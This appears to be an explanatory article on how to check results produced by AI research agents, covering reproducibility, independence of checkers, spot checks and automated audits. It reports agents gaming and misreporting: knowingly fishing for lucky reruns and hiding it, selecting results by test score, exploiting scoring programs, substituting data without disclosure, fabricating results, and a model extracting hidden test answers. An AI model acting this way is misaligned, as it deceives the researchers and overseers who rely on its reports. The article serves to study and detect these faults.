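# Independent validation of AI-generated research results

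## What it means to check a research result

Independent validation of a research result means that someone who did not produce it checks whether the evidence supports the claim. Scientists have long done this for one another through peer review, repeated experiments and audits of data and code. They now also have to do it for research agents, which are AI systems that carry out steps of a research project, such as running experiments or writing up results, and choose their own next action. That choice distinguishes an agent from a chatbot that a scientist steers at every step. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction.

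### A research agent at work

Most research agents are language models running in a loop. The model reads its instructions and the results so far and writes a command, a computer runs it, and the output is added to what the model reads next. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents of this kind the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. Each agent had six days, a virtual machine, the open web, $3,000 of credit for calls to its language model and further credit for rented graphics processors. The agents surveyed the literature, proposed hypotheses, handed subtasks to subagents, ran hundreds of experiments and kept a research log. They revised their drafts using AI reviewing tools and supplied code to regenerate every result. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the work and rejected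 both submissions, partly because the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), even the choice of question was left to the agent. In each of five runs, the agent wrote 15 to 17 candidate questions, sent its top five to a different model for criticism and picked one. In one run, the question was whether satellite data help match wetlands with similar water regimes. The agent filed its plans before running the experiments that used them and finished a draft after 6.5 to 11.7 hours of work. A reviewer model from another family then reran the study from its records, and the agent had two hours to respond.

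An invented example shows what there is to check in the result of such a run. A company asks a research agent to build a classifier that sorts customers' messages into urgent and not urgent. The agent finds two exports from the company's mail system, each with 5,000 messages that staff have labelled, and joins them into one file of 10,000. It shuffles the file, trains the classifier on 8,000 messages and tests it on the other 2,000. The classifier gets 1,800 of those right, so the agent reports an accuracy of 90%.

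However, the two exports share 3,750 messages. After the shuffle, 1,200 of the 2,000 test messages have an exact copy among the training messages. The classifier has in effect memorised these and gets all of them right. It gets 600 of the other 800 test messages right, which is 75%.

A checker could look at six parts of this result:

- The claim is the sentence that people will act on: the classifier labels new messages correctly nine times in ten.
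- The data are the two exports, the joined file and its split into training and test messages.
- The code joins the exports, shuffles the file and trains the classifier.
- The scoring program compares the classifier's labels with the staff's labels and counts the matches. Its output is an automated metric, a score that a program computes without anyone reading the work.
- The trace is the step-by-step record of what the agent did, including its commands, outputs and written reasoning. In this case it would show the agent joining the exports without looking for repeats. Traces are often missing in practice: of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with their code, but only 38% with the traces or random seeds needed to reproduce a run.
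- The text is the write-up, with its account of the method and its table of scores.

The code runs as intended, the scoring program counts correctly, and the text reports the count accurately. The fault is in the data split. Most of the test messages were not new, so the number does not support the claim, which is about new messages.

In machine learning, leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the model during training and inflates its score. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) distinguish eight types of leakage, including duplicates shared between training and test data. They collected reports of leakage and related errors affecting 329 papers in 17 scientific fields, and they regard that count as a lower bound.

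### Reproducibility, replication and validity

A result is reproducible if running the same code on the same data gives the same result. The usual reference, the US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), defines reproducibility as obtaining "consistent results using the same input data; computational steps, methods, and code", under the same conditions of analysis. The invented classifier passes this test easily. If the agent's script fixes the random seed, the number that determines the shuffle, everyone who runs it will count 1,800 correct labels out of 2,000. According to the same report, exact reproducibility does not guarantee a correct computation, because an undetected error in the code can produce the same wrong answer each time.

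The National Academies define replication as a new study that addresses the same scientific question and collects its own data, while the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), computing's main professional society, focuses on who developed the materials. It awards a "Results Replicated" badge when a separate group gets the same result with materials that group developed entirely by itself, according to ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020). A definition for research agents has to cover both cases, so replication here means a new study, with new data or a fresh implementation, that reaches the same finding.

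For the classifier it matters a great deal which of the two the checker chooses.

| Check | What differs from the original | What the checker finds |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun of the agent's script | Nothing | 90%, every time |
| Second copy of the agent, given the same two exports | The shuffle and details of the code | About 90% |
| Another team's own program, run on the joined file | All of the code | About 90% |
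| Test on 1,000 messages from the following month | The data | About 75% |
| Search for test messages that also occur in the training data | Nothing; the checker reads the split | 1,200 copies among 2,000 test messages |

The second copy of the agent confirms the wrong number even though it shuffles the messages differently. In the joined file, 7,500 rows have a duplicate. Any random split puts about a fifth of these rows, 1,500, in the test set, and about four fifths of those have their duplicate in the training set. About 1,200 messages therefore leak again. Another team's program will have the same leak unless the team happens to remove duplicates before splitting the file.

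Testing on new messages exposes the problem but does not explain it, because the drop to 75% might also come from an ordinary month-to-month change in what customers write about. Someone can find the cause directly by comparing the two halves of the split with a few lines of code. New data also does not help if the team repeats the original mistake. A team that collected two fresh exports with the same overlap, joined them and shuffled them would get 90% again and report a successful replication. The National Academies note that a successful replication does not guarantee that the original result was correct, and that a single failed one does not conclusively refute it.

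The classifier result lacks validity. A result is valid if it supports the claim that its producer draws from it. The National Academies include a similar question in a list of general questions about scientific results, namely whether the data and analysis support the result when somebody checks them. The committee treats this as a matter of reproducibility, which another researcher can settle by recomputing. The classifier is a reason to keep a separate word for validity, because recomputing establishes that this file and this code yield 90%, but not whether the classifier's score on these 2,000 messages is a good guide to its accuracy on the next 2,000. Validity also depends on how much the claim asserts. The result does support the narrower claim that the classifier scored 90% on this test file, but the company has no use for that claim.

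The meanings of "reproduce" and "replicate" vary between fields. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, sorted publications into three groups. Some make no distinction; the political scientist Gary King, in an influential 1995 article, used "replication" for everything. Others use "reproduce" for the rerun and "replicate" for the new study, as geophysicists, statisticians and epidemiologists did by 2006. A third group reverses the two meanings, a usage that Barba traces to a 2009 machine-learning workshop paper. ACM belonged to this group until 2020, when it swapped its definitions to match other fields.

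Some authors require more than a matching rerun to call a result reproducible. For Kapoor and Narayanan, the researcher must also have analysed the data correctly, so the classifier result is irreproducible by their definition but fully reproducible by the National Academies'. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, a summary of a large study of the social and behavioural sciences, uses the term "robustness" for testing the same question on the same data with a different analysis. The closest example in the table is the other team's program.

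### Three kinds of independence

A 1993 National Academies report on Space Shuttle software called independence the "most misunderstood" characteristic of outside checking. The word is confusing partly because it covers three separate conditions: the checker is a different person, team or model from the one that produced the result, the checker uses a different method or different data, or the checker has no stake in the outcome.

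Software engineers divide independence in a similar way. NASA's *IV&V Services Overview*, which describes how outside groups examine the agency's software, adopts three parameters from the engineering association IEEE. Technical independence means the checkers apply their own expertise to the product. Managerial independence means a separate organisation runs the check and decides which parts to test and how. Financial independence means the developer does not control the budget for the check. Managerial and financial independence both guard against checkers having a stake in the outcome or being pressured by those who do.

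A check can have some kinds of independence and lack others. Suppose a separate auditor with no stake in the classifier reruns the agent's script. The auditor still gets 90%, because the data and the method are the agent's own. If the agent instead tests its classifier on next month's messages, it gets 75%, which reveals the fault without any outsider. The National Academies likewise allow that the original investigators may replicate their own work in their own laboratory. But if the agent has a stake in the result, it might leave the 75% out of the write-up. A rival company might write its own code and collect its own messages, and yet stand to gain if the result fails.

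Real checks tend to be independent in some ways but not in others. The experts who graded the agents' papers for Kirgis and colleagues had no part in producing them and knew the subject very well. But they had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions, which Kirgis and colleagues list as a possible source of bias. In the runs that Fujimura reports, the reviewer came from a different model family but reran the agent's own code on the agent's own data. It reproduced the numbers in all five drafts. Its main objections were about interpretation and came from comparing the conclusions with the plans and records.

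With language models, a different producer may also add less than one would expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models from three companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) which of two responses was better, for 400 pairs with known answers. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their mistakes tended to fall on the same pairs, with an average correlation of 0.56 between their errors. A standard approximation converts this into a number of independent judges. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, together they carry about as much information as

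*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

judges who err independently. For three judges and a correlation of 0.56 that is 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4.

It is less settled how much a shared developer matters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially higher correlations between models that share a developer or a base architecture. Among the strongest models, Hossain and colleagues found hardly any difference between pairs from the same developer and pairs from different ones. Both studies found that more accurate models share more of their errors. Both tested models on short questions, not whole research projects, so the figure of 1.4 should not be applied unchanged to research projects. Still, these findings are a good reason not to count the agreement of a second model, let alone a second copy of the same one, as a full second opinion.

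In the strict sense, an outside checker is a person or system that did not produce the result, does not share its producer's tools or assumptions, and does not gain from its success.

### Spot checks

Outside checkers of this kind are scarce, and agents can produce more studies than they can check. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes an experiment in which 936 agents published 936 studies within 12 weeks. Nobody will examine all of those closely. A spot check is the close examination of a chosen sample of results. The checker traces each sampled claim back to the number behind it, then to the scoring program and the code, and then to the data, reading the trace where there is one. In the classifier's case, the checker would reach the joined file fairly soon and ask whether any message occurs in it twice.

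Peer reviewers read every submission, but they work mainly from the text. Kirgis and colleagues point out that NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, tells its reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but does not expect them to verify every line. A reviewer of the classifier paper would read that the agent tested on 2,000 messages it had not used for training. That sentence describes the procedure correctly but does not reveal the overlap. Kapoor and Narayanan found the same difficulty in published work on predicting civil wars. Leakage had undermined every paper in their review that claimed that complex machine-learning models outperformed an older statistical method, and reading the papers would not have revealed any of the errors.

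Full replication takes much more work than a spot check. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 published claims in new studies. The researchers used the original materials where these were relevant and available, had each protocol reviewed in advance, and made most of the studies large enough to be almost certain of detecting an effect of the original size. The original pattern reappeared with statistical significance for 151 of the claims. A spot check tests only whether the evidence at hand supports the claim, usually using materials that already exist. It can include a little replication when that takes little effort. A hundred freshly labelled messages would be enough to cast serious doubt on the classifier if it got 75 or fewer right, since a program that is right nine times in ten will almost never score that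 low.

How much a checker can learn from a spot check about the unexamined results depends on how many results they examine and who picks them. NASA's managerial independence includes the checkers' right to choose what they test, and the same right matters when checking the work of research agents. Fujimura notes that the developers of The AI Scientist-v2, an earlier research agent, chose its most promising complete output to submit to a workshop. Someone who examines a paper chosen this way, however carefully, learns very little about the outputs that were not chosen.

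## Errors that survive a rerun

A rerun is cheap and worth doing, because the number in an agent's paper quite often does not come from the code submitted with it. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, found this when they audited 75 papers by five research agents. All five agents used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each wrote three papers on each of five optimisation problems from computer systems research, such as lowering the cost of sending data across cloud networks. Every problem came with an official scoring program. The audit had four checks:

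- Score verification reruns the submitted code with the official scoring program and compares the result with the number in the paper.
- The specification check looks for code that breaks the rules of the task, for instance by hard-coding answers. Five language-model judges vote and the majority decides.
- Reference verification looks up every bibliography entry in scholarly databases.
- The alignment check compares the paper's method section with the code, again by a majority vote of language-model judges.

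People then reviewed every score, rule violation and reference that the audit had flagged, and a sample of the alignment verdicts.

| Research agent | Score repeated on rerun | Broke the task's rules | References that do not exist | Method section matches code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
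| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |

Rerunning the code reproduced the score for 42 of the 60 papers checked this way. Meng and colleagues left out one of the five problems because its score depends on the speed of the hardware. Many of the 18 failures were serious. In four papers by The AI Scientist-v2, the model that wrote the text had access to the scores of every experiment in the project and reported one that belonged to different code. In one of these papers, the submitted program scores 22.79, but the text gives 25.39. DeepScientist presented a cost as if higher were better, so a result worse than the baseline looked like an improvement.

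The Google team that designed the audit also built ScientistOne, the agent with the best record, and built it to meet the standard that the audit measures. The team had to adapt the other four agents to the tasks, and it attributes most of The AI Scientist-v2's rule violations to a poor fit between that agent's search procedure and the task format. The ranking is therefore weaker evidence than the individual faults, most of which people confirmed by hand. Meng and colleagues did not measure how many faults the audit missed, and they expect the true failure rate to be higher.

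A matching score shows that the code produces the number. The errors below leave that match intact.

### The best of many runs

Training the same model twice usually produces slightly different scores, because training starts from random values and takes the data in random order. An agent can exploit this variation by training the model many times and reporting the best run, without changing the data or the scoring program.

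Suppose an agent's new training method has no effect. The baseline and the new method both score 70.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs. The agent trains ten models with the method and keeps the best one.

How large a gain should it expect to see? Assume that the scores follow a normal distribution, and measure each gain in standard deviations. The largest of ten gains is below *x* only if all ten are below *x*. If Φ(*x*) is the probability that a single gain is below *x*, the probability for all ten is Φ(*x*)¹⁰. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the largest gain, 10 *φ*(*x*) Φ(*x*)⁹, where *φ* is the normal density. Its average is

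∫ *x* · 10 *φ*(*x*) Φ(*x*)⁹ d*x* ≈ 1.54.

The best of ten runs is expected to score 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation is 0.5 points, reporting only the best run would show an expected gain of 0.77 points for a method that has no effect.

| Number of runs | Expected gain of the best run, in standard deviations | In points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
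| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |

Most of the inflation comes from the first few runs, so an agent does not need an enormous budget to produce it.

A checker who loads the saved model and scores it on the same test data gets 70.77 again. Retraining from the same random seed also gives 70.77, as long as the software behaves identically. Fresh runs with new seeds average 70.0, and a few are enough to show this. The average of five has a standard error of 0.22 points (0.5 divided by the square root of 5), so a true gain of 0.77 would be clearly distinguishable from zero. Giving the baseline ten attempts as well would also reveal the error, because its best run would be expected to reach 70.77 too.

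New test data are a less reliable check here. If the winning model was just lucky with the original test questions, its score will fall back to 70.0 on new ones. But random variation in training may have made it slightly better than the models from other runs. It would then keep some of its lead on any data, and the agent would still be wrong to credit the method.

In InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI, two recent agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had to invent a new way to train a language model further after its initial training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). They had to find their own ideas, implement them, analyse the results and improve on a strong existing baseline. Epoch compared their gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had never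 seen the recent paper that described SDPO and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor).

Neither method came close to matching SDPO. On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline, but it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method that was within the scope of the task, the figure fell to 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that the agent had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

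Both agents nevertheless reported inflated results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the random variation. Their transcripts show that both knew this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model from different points in its training). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and only for some of its measures, while GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention its reruns at all.

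The write-ups also described the agents' mechanisms at length without making clear that the mechanisms did very little. They barely acknowledged earlier work, even where an agent's own reasoning showed that it had built on that work. Owen and Bye did not find the write-ups directly untrue, but the omissions were misleading, and rerunning the code would not reveal them.

Newer agents had an advantage because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by reimplementing part of SDPO, but its write-up did not mention SDPO, even though the agent had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. A rerun would have confirmed Astra's score, which was real, but would not have corrected the false impression of where the method came from. A checker could find the method's origin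 by reading the trace or searching the literature.

InnovationEval has so far used only one human paper for comparison, so it doesn't show how often agents fish for good runs. It does show that capable agents sometimes do so knowingly. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing the task it was meant to measure. They leave open whether the agents meant to cheat or were confused.

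### Choosing what to report by test score

An agent can also run each experiment only once and still report an inflated score, if it uses the test data to choose between experiments. Machine-learning researchers normally train models on one part of their data, compare them on a second part, called validation data, and use a third part, the test data, once at the end. The test data are then held out, meaning kept from the researcher or agent until the final test. They are no longer held out once the agent uses them to decide which experiment to write up.

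The inflation is easy to miss because some of the gain may be real. Suppose an agent tries ten methods whose true gains average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the choice of test questions adds random error with the same standard deviation. The measured gains then have a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.71 points. The best of the ten is expected to score 1.54 standard deviations above the average, which is a gain of 1.09 points. Half of the variance in the measured gains is real, so on average half of the winner's gain is real. A rerun on the same test data gives 1.09 points again, while new test data give about 0.54 on average.

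In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether two research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, select results in this way. Both agents are now old. They ran the second with OpenAI's o3-mini as the coding model, which is several generations behind current ones.

The experiments used an invented task so that it could not have appeared in any model's training data. Each example is a sequence of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the correct label is "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. Because Luo and colleagues controlled the rules, the data and the difficulty, they could test for each of four suspected faults separately.

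| Suspected fault | Test | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy datasets | The agent picks four of 20 datasets with meaningless names | Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list. The AI Scientist-v2 favoured easy ones if it saw the best earlier scores |
| Training on test data | Flipped labels put a ceiling on honest accuracy | Not found, but both agents made undocumented changes to the data |
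| Reporting the more flattering measure | Label errors lower one of two equally reasonable measures | Not found, though the agents' choices of measure were arbitrary |
| Choosing results by test score | The researchers swap the test scores of five candidate experiments | Found in both agents |

For the last test, the researchers took five experiments from a project. The experiments ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. The researchers asked the part of the agent that selects results to choose one. Then they reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score, and asked again. If the agent had ignored the test scores, its choices would have stayed the same.

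Over 200 trials, The AI Scientist-v2 chose the top-ranked experiment 82% of the time with the original scores and 31.5% of the time after the swap. Its selection rate for the bottom-ranked experiment rose from 0% to 49%. The effect on Agent Laboratory was smaller. It chose the top-ranked experiment 78.5% of the time before the swap and 43.5% after, while its rate for the bottom-ranked one rose from 1% to 10%.

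This can happen without any intention to deceive, because in both agents the component that picks the most promising result has access to the test scores and will naturally use them. The developers did not dispute the findings. Samuel Schmidgall, who helped build Agent Laboratory, said they were worth taking seriously, according to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*. Jeff Clune, speaking for The AI Scientist-v2, said its makers do not advise publishing its output as is.

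More recent agents still misuse test data, though apparently not in most projects. Lee, Kim and colleagues (*Into the Unknown*, 2026) had nine agents write 135 papers on open scientific problems and found that 23 of them had used held-out data during development.

The trace can expose this error because it contains the experiments that the agent did not report. Luo and colleagues gave a language model a set of agent-written projects, half of which had one of the four faults. The model classified 51% of the projects correctly from the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% when it also had the traces and code. If a checker finds that an agent chose by test score, only data that the agent never saw can show how much of the gain is real.

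### Exploiting the scoring program

A scoring program measures a few properties of a solution, and the rest are assumed to hold. If an agent finds a property that the program does not check, it can sometimes raise its score by sacrificing that property. A rerun uses the same scoring program, so it does not check that property either.

The audit by Meng and colleagues contains a clear case in LLM-SQL, one of the five problems. The rows of a table go to a language model one after another, and the model can reuse earlier computation when a row begins with the same text as a previous one. The task is to arrange the table so that this happens as often as possible. DeepScientist's program ordered the columns differently in different blocks of rows, then put the original column names back on top. More rows began with the same text, but some values were now under the wrong column names, which corrupted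 the table. In a customer table, for example, cities could end up under "surname" in some rows and under "city" in others.

The scoring program counted rows and characters but did not check whether the values were still in the right columns. It gave a score of 0.697, which the rerun confirmed. Only two of the five language-model judges flagged the problem, so the audit did not count the paper as a violation. AI-Researcher used the same trick, and in that case a majority of the judges flagged it.

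ScientistOne, Google's own system, also used the trick in one of its papers. Only one of the five judges flagged that paper, so the system's official result is zero violations in 15 papers. All 12 of its rerun papers passed score verification, including this one. Meng and colleagues disclose the case and take the fact that three agents found the trick separately as evidence of a weakness in the benchmark itself.

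More searching makes such exploits more likely. When Meng and colleagues let ScientistOne evaluate up to 100 solutions per problem, their auditor flagged almost none of its LLM-SQL solutions for gaming the score. The share rose to about 50% with a limit of 200 and about 70% with a limit of 500. They ran each setting only once, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the increase is plausible because a search keeps whatever scores highest, and a longer search has more chances to find an exploit and refine it.

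Exploits can also severely distort a measurement. Before GPT-5.6 Sol was released, the evaluator METR (2026) tested it on a set of software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

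METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would need) that a model completes half the time. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports an estimate of about 11.3 hours if the model's cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. These were tests of a model and not research papers, but the same sort of program scores research agents, and Anthropic has found reward hacking in its own automated researchers.

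To find an exploit, a checker has to look at what the solution does and decide whether that serves the task's purpose. In the LLM-SQL case, comparing a few rows of the rearranged table with the original would be enough. A second scoring program can help if its author did not copy the first one's assumptions. It might check, for example, that each value is still in its own column.

### Undocumented changes of data

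An agent sometimes replaces the data it was given with a small sample to save time, or with artificial data because the real file is awkward to load. Researchers do this legitimately while testing their code. It becomes an error when the agent reports the score on the substitute as if it were the score on the real data.

Luo and colleagues found this while looking for something else. They had built a dataset with 10,000 test examples and randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels. Even an agent that found the hidden rule perfectly would disagree with the flipped labels, so its accuracy should have been about 80% or 70%, respectively. A much higher accuracy would suggest that the agent had trained on the test data.

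In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist-v2 reported accuracies between 97% and 100%. The researchers inspected the code and found that the agent had drawn a smaller sample from the dataset or made up a new dataset, although its instructions included a script for loading the full data. They found no training on test data. The agent also sampled or made up data in a fifth run, which scored 80.3%. Some of the resulting papers did not disclose the change.

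Agent Laboratory changed the data in two of its 20 runs and did not disclose the change in either paper. In one run, it tested on a subset and scored 71%, just over the ceiling of 70%. In the other, it generated artificial data, writing in its log that this would speed up training or prototyping. That run scored 66%, less than the agent could have got with the real data, so the substitution looks more like a shortcut it never reversed than an attempt to raise the score. Either way, readers are given a score for a dataset that the paper does not mention.

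If an agent's code replaces the intended dataset with a sample or artificial examples, a rerun uses the same replacement data and produces the same accuracy. Reading the paper does not help much either, because it describes the dataset the agent was supposed to use.

Luo and colleagues knew the highest accuracy that an honest agent could reach. With real data nobody knows this ceiling, and an accuracy of 97% may be valid. A checker can still look at which file the program opens, how many rows it scores and where the labels come from. If the task supplied 10,000 test examples and the program scored 500, the paper should say so. The checker should preferably also run the finished model on their own copy of the test data, because no substitution in the agent's script can affect the result of that run.

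### Text that describes a different method

A paper can be wrong about what produced its score even when the code, data and scoring program are all correct. A reader who implements the method from that description will build something different, and may credit the gain to a component that never existed.

ScientistOne's only failure in the alignment check was of this kind. In a paper on cloud network costs, it described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" in which a language model guides an evolutionary search, but the submitted program is a fixed routing procedure that never calls a language model. Rerunning the program gave the same score. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), a later summary of the work for Google, attributes "hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers" to the competing agents, although the original paper reports the phrase from ScientistOne itself.

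A matching score is weak evidence that a paper describes its method correctly. DeepScientist passed score verification in 11 of 12 papers, but its method section matched the code in only 5 of 15. Of the ten mismatched papers, at most three were on the problem without a score check and at most one had failed the check, so at least six had a reproducible score but a method section that did not match the code.

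AutoResearchClaw had the worst alignment, which Meng and colleagues traced to its writing the code and the paper in separate phases. The model that writes the paper is not shown how the program works, so it has to infer a method from the experiment records. One paper presented a system called STAR, with a compact way of encoding conflicts between database transactions and a fast approximate model of their cost, but the code contains neither. The paper narrowly failed score verification, with a reported score of 3,311 against a rerun average of 3,214. With a slightly luckier run, it would have passed while still describing an algorithm that the code does not implement.

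Current agents still have this problem. Lee and colleagues asked scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose follow-up studies to 15 of their own papers and to state what a good follow-up must contain. The nine agents also received rules of conduct, for example that every number in the paper must trace to a log entry. Of the 135 papers the agents wrote, 114 failed the integrity check. Ninety did not match the code or the agreed protocol, 85 contained numbers that contradicted the records, and 68 reported work that the agent had not done.

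A single violation was enough to fail a paper. All 15 papers by Claude Fable 5 failed, compared with 11 by Claude Opus 5.5 and 4 by GPT-6 Astra, none of which had a mismatch between paper and code. Lee and colleagues also used GPT-6 Astra as the judge, so its lead deserves some caution.

Claims of work that never happened are especially hard to catch with a rerun, because there is no code to fail. In one of these projects, Fable 5 planned to test four families of kernels (a kind of mathematical function) at two values of a parameter, but its launch script included them at only one value, so four planned experiments never started. It then wrote a program to check that all the experiments had finished. This program took its list of experiments from the launch script and reported that 41 of 41 were complete. Rerunning it would have given the same result, but comparing the list with the original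 plan would have revealed the missing experiments.

Agents may also invent results when an experiment fails. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had the coding agent Claude Code run experiments for ten machine-learning research tasks and found fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of cases. The agent tended to produce them after its programs had failed to run. It used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and ten tasks is a small sample, so the figure is a poor guide to how often current agents do this.

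An invented number survives a rerun if the agent typed it into the program as a constant, because the code will output it every time. An accuracy computed from made-up measurements survives for the same reason. A rerun will not reproduce a number that appears only in the text. Lee and colleagues found constants presented as computed results in only 2 of their 135 papers. To catch such a constant, a checker has to trace the number back through the program to either a measurement or a line where the agent typed it in.

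## What automated checkers catch and miss

It takes a person a long time to trace a number back through an agent's program, but a computer can do it for every number in every paper. Research agents already produce more than people can read. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes agents that spent a few weeks producing research notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, and estimates that a full review would take months.

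Automated checkers have advantages besides speed. A proof checker is more reliable than any human referee on the specific question it checks. Simple rules can find contradictions without raising false alarms, and AI reviewers have found faults that specialists missed in the same material. But each kind of checker always or usually misses certain faults.

### Formal proof checkers

Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. The author states the theorem in that language and then supplies a proof. Every step must follow from axioms, definitions or earlier theorems by a fixed rule of logic. A small core program, called the kernel, checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails.

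If a proof checker's kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, no matter who wrote the proof or how. An AI system may have guessed most of the steps or tried a million dead ends first. Readers have to trust the kernel, but it is small enough for experts to inspect, and other programmers can write their own version and recheck the proof.

Formal proofs leave people less to review. A specialist reading an ordinary draft from *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* has to follow the whole argument and look for gaps. When the proof is formal, the checker does this, and the specialist only has to read the statement of the theorem, its definitions and its assumptions, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

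However, somebody does have to read them, because the checker cannot tell whether the formal statement means what the paper claims. Suppose an agent claims to have found a fast algorithm for an optimisation problem. Let *T*(*n*) be the largest number of steps that the algorithm needs for an input of size *n*. "Fast" here means that a polynomial, such as *n*³, limits the number of steps:

There is a polynomial *P* such that, for every *n*, *T*(*n*) ≤ *P*(*n*).

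The agent writes this in the formal language with two phrases in the wrong order:

For every *n*, there is a polynomial *P* such that *T*(*n*) ≤ *P*(*n*).

The second statement allows a different polynomial for each input size, so it is true of every algorithm that always finishes. If the algorithm needs 2ⁿ steps, the constant polynomial 1,024 is enough for *n* = 10, and 2,048 for *n* = 11. Lean would correctly accept a proof of this statement, even though the algorithm could take longer than the age of the universe on an input of size 100.

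Lean's definitions can give a theorem a different meaning from the one a mathematician would expect. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers cannot be negative, and dividing by zero gives 0 by convention. An agent can also assume the hardest step as an extra axiom, or leave a placeholder where the proof should be. Lean can list all the axioms and placeholders that a proof relies on, so a reviewer should always ask for that list.

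In physical science, the assumptions may also fail to describe the real system. Most of what research agents produce is not a theorem. No proof can establish that the classifier from the earlier example will label next month's messages correctly.

### Rules and reruns

For experimental results, the closest equivalent to a proof checker is a program that compares a study's records with one another. The ScientistOne audit ran checks of this kind when it reran scores and looked up references.

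*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested a system called CrossAudit, which requires an agent to label each number in its report with the file it came from and the exact passage. A program then looks up the passage and checks that it contains the number. Other rules check that quantities have units, that every input file exists, and that a calculation reported as having converged meets its own threshold.

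To measure what such rules catch, Dong started from 74 correct solutions to scientific programming problems. Dong packaged each program with a log of its run, a results file and a short report, then made a faulty copy of each package. In 49 of the copies, the report, the results file and the log contradicted each other. In the other 25, all three contained the same wrong number, off by a factor of 1,000 or by 5%.

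The rules flagged all 49 contradictory packages and none of the 74 sound ones. They missed all 25 packages with a consistent error, because they only compare the records with each other, and these records agreed.

Rerunning the program is more useful against this kind of fabrication because the program still produces the right number, which can be compared with the reported one. The rerun missed only four faults, all in numbers very close to zero, where the change was smaller than the comparison's tolerance.

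A rerun is harder to interpret when the checker has to reconstruct part of the experiment. SAI Labs had AI agents rerun experiments from papers selected for oral presentation at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, according to Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*. Of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the agents reproduced more than two claims in only 34 and more than 80% of the claims in eight.

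These figures are less damning than they sound because they combine errors by the authors with failures by the agents. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, give an idea of how common agent failures can be. They collected 1,029 results from 36 machine-learning papers, all of which people had already reproduced from the authors' code. Four AI agents then tried to reproduce them from the same code, and 11% to 32% of the attempts failed, depending on the agent. When the agents received a repaired version of the code with clear instructions, only 5% to 9% failed.

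In one case, the released code gave all 10,000 test images the same label. The agent got a loss (a measure of error) of 8.898, while the paper reported 2.303. With the labels repaired, the agent got 2.288, so the paper's number was fine despite the faulty code.

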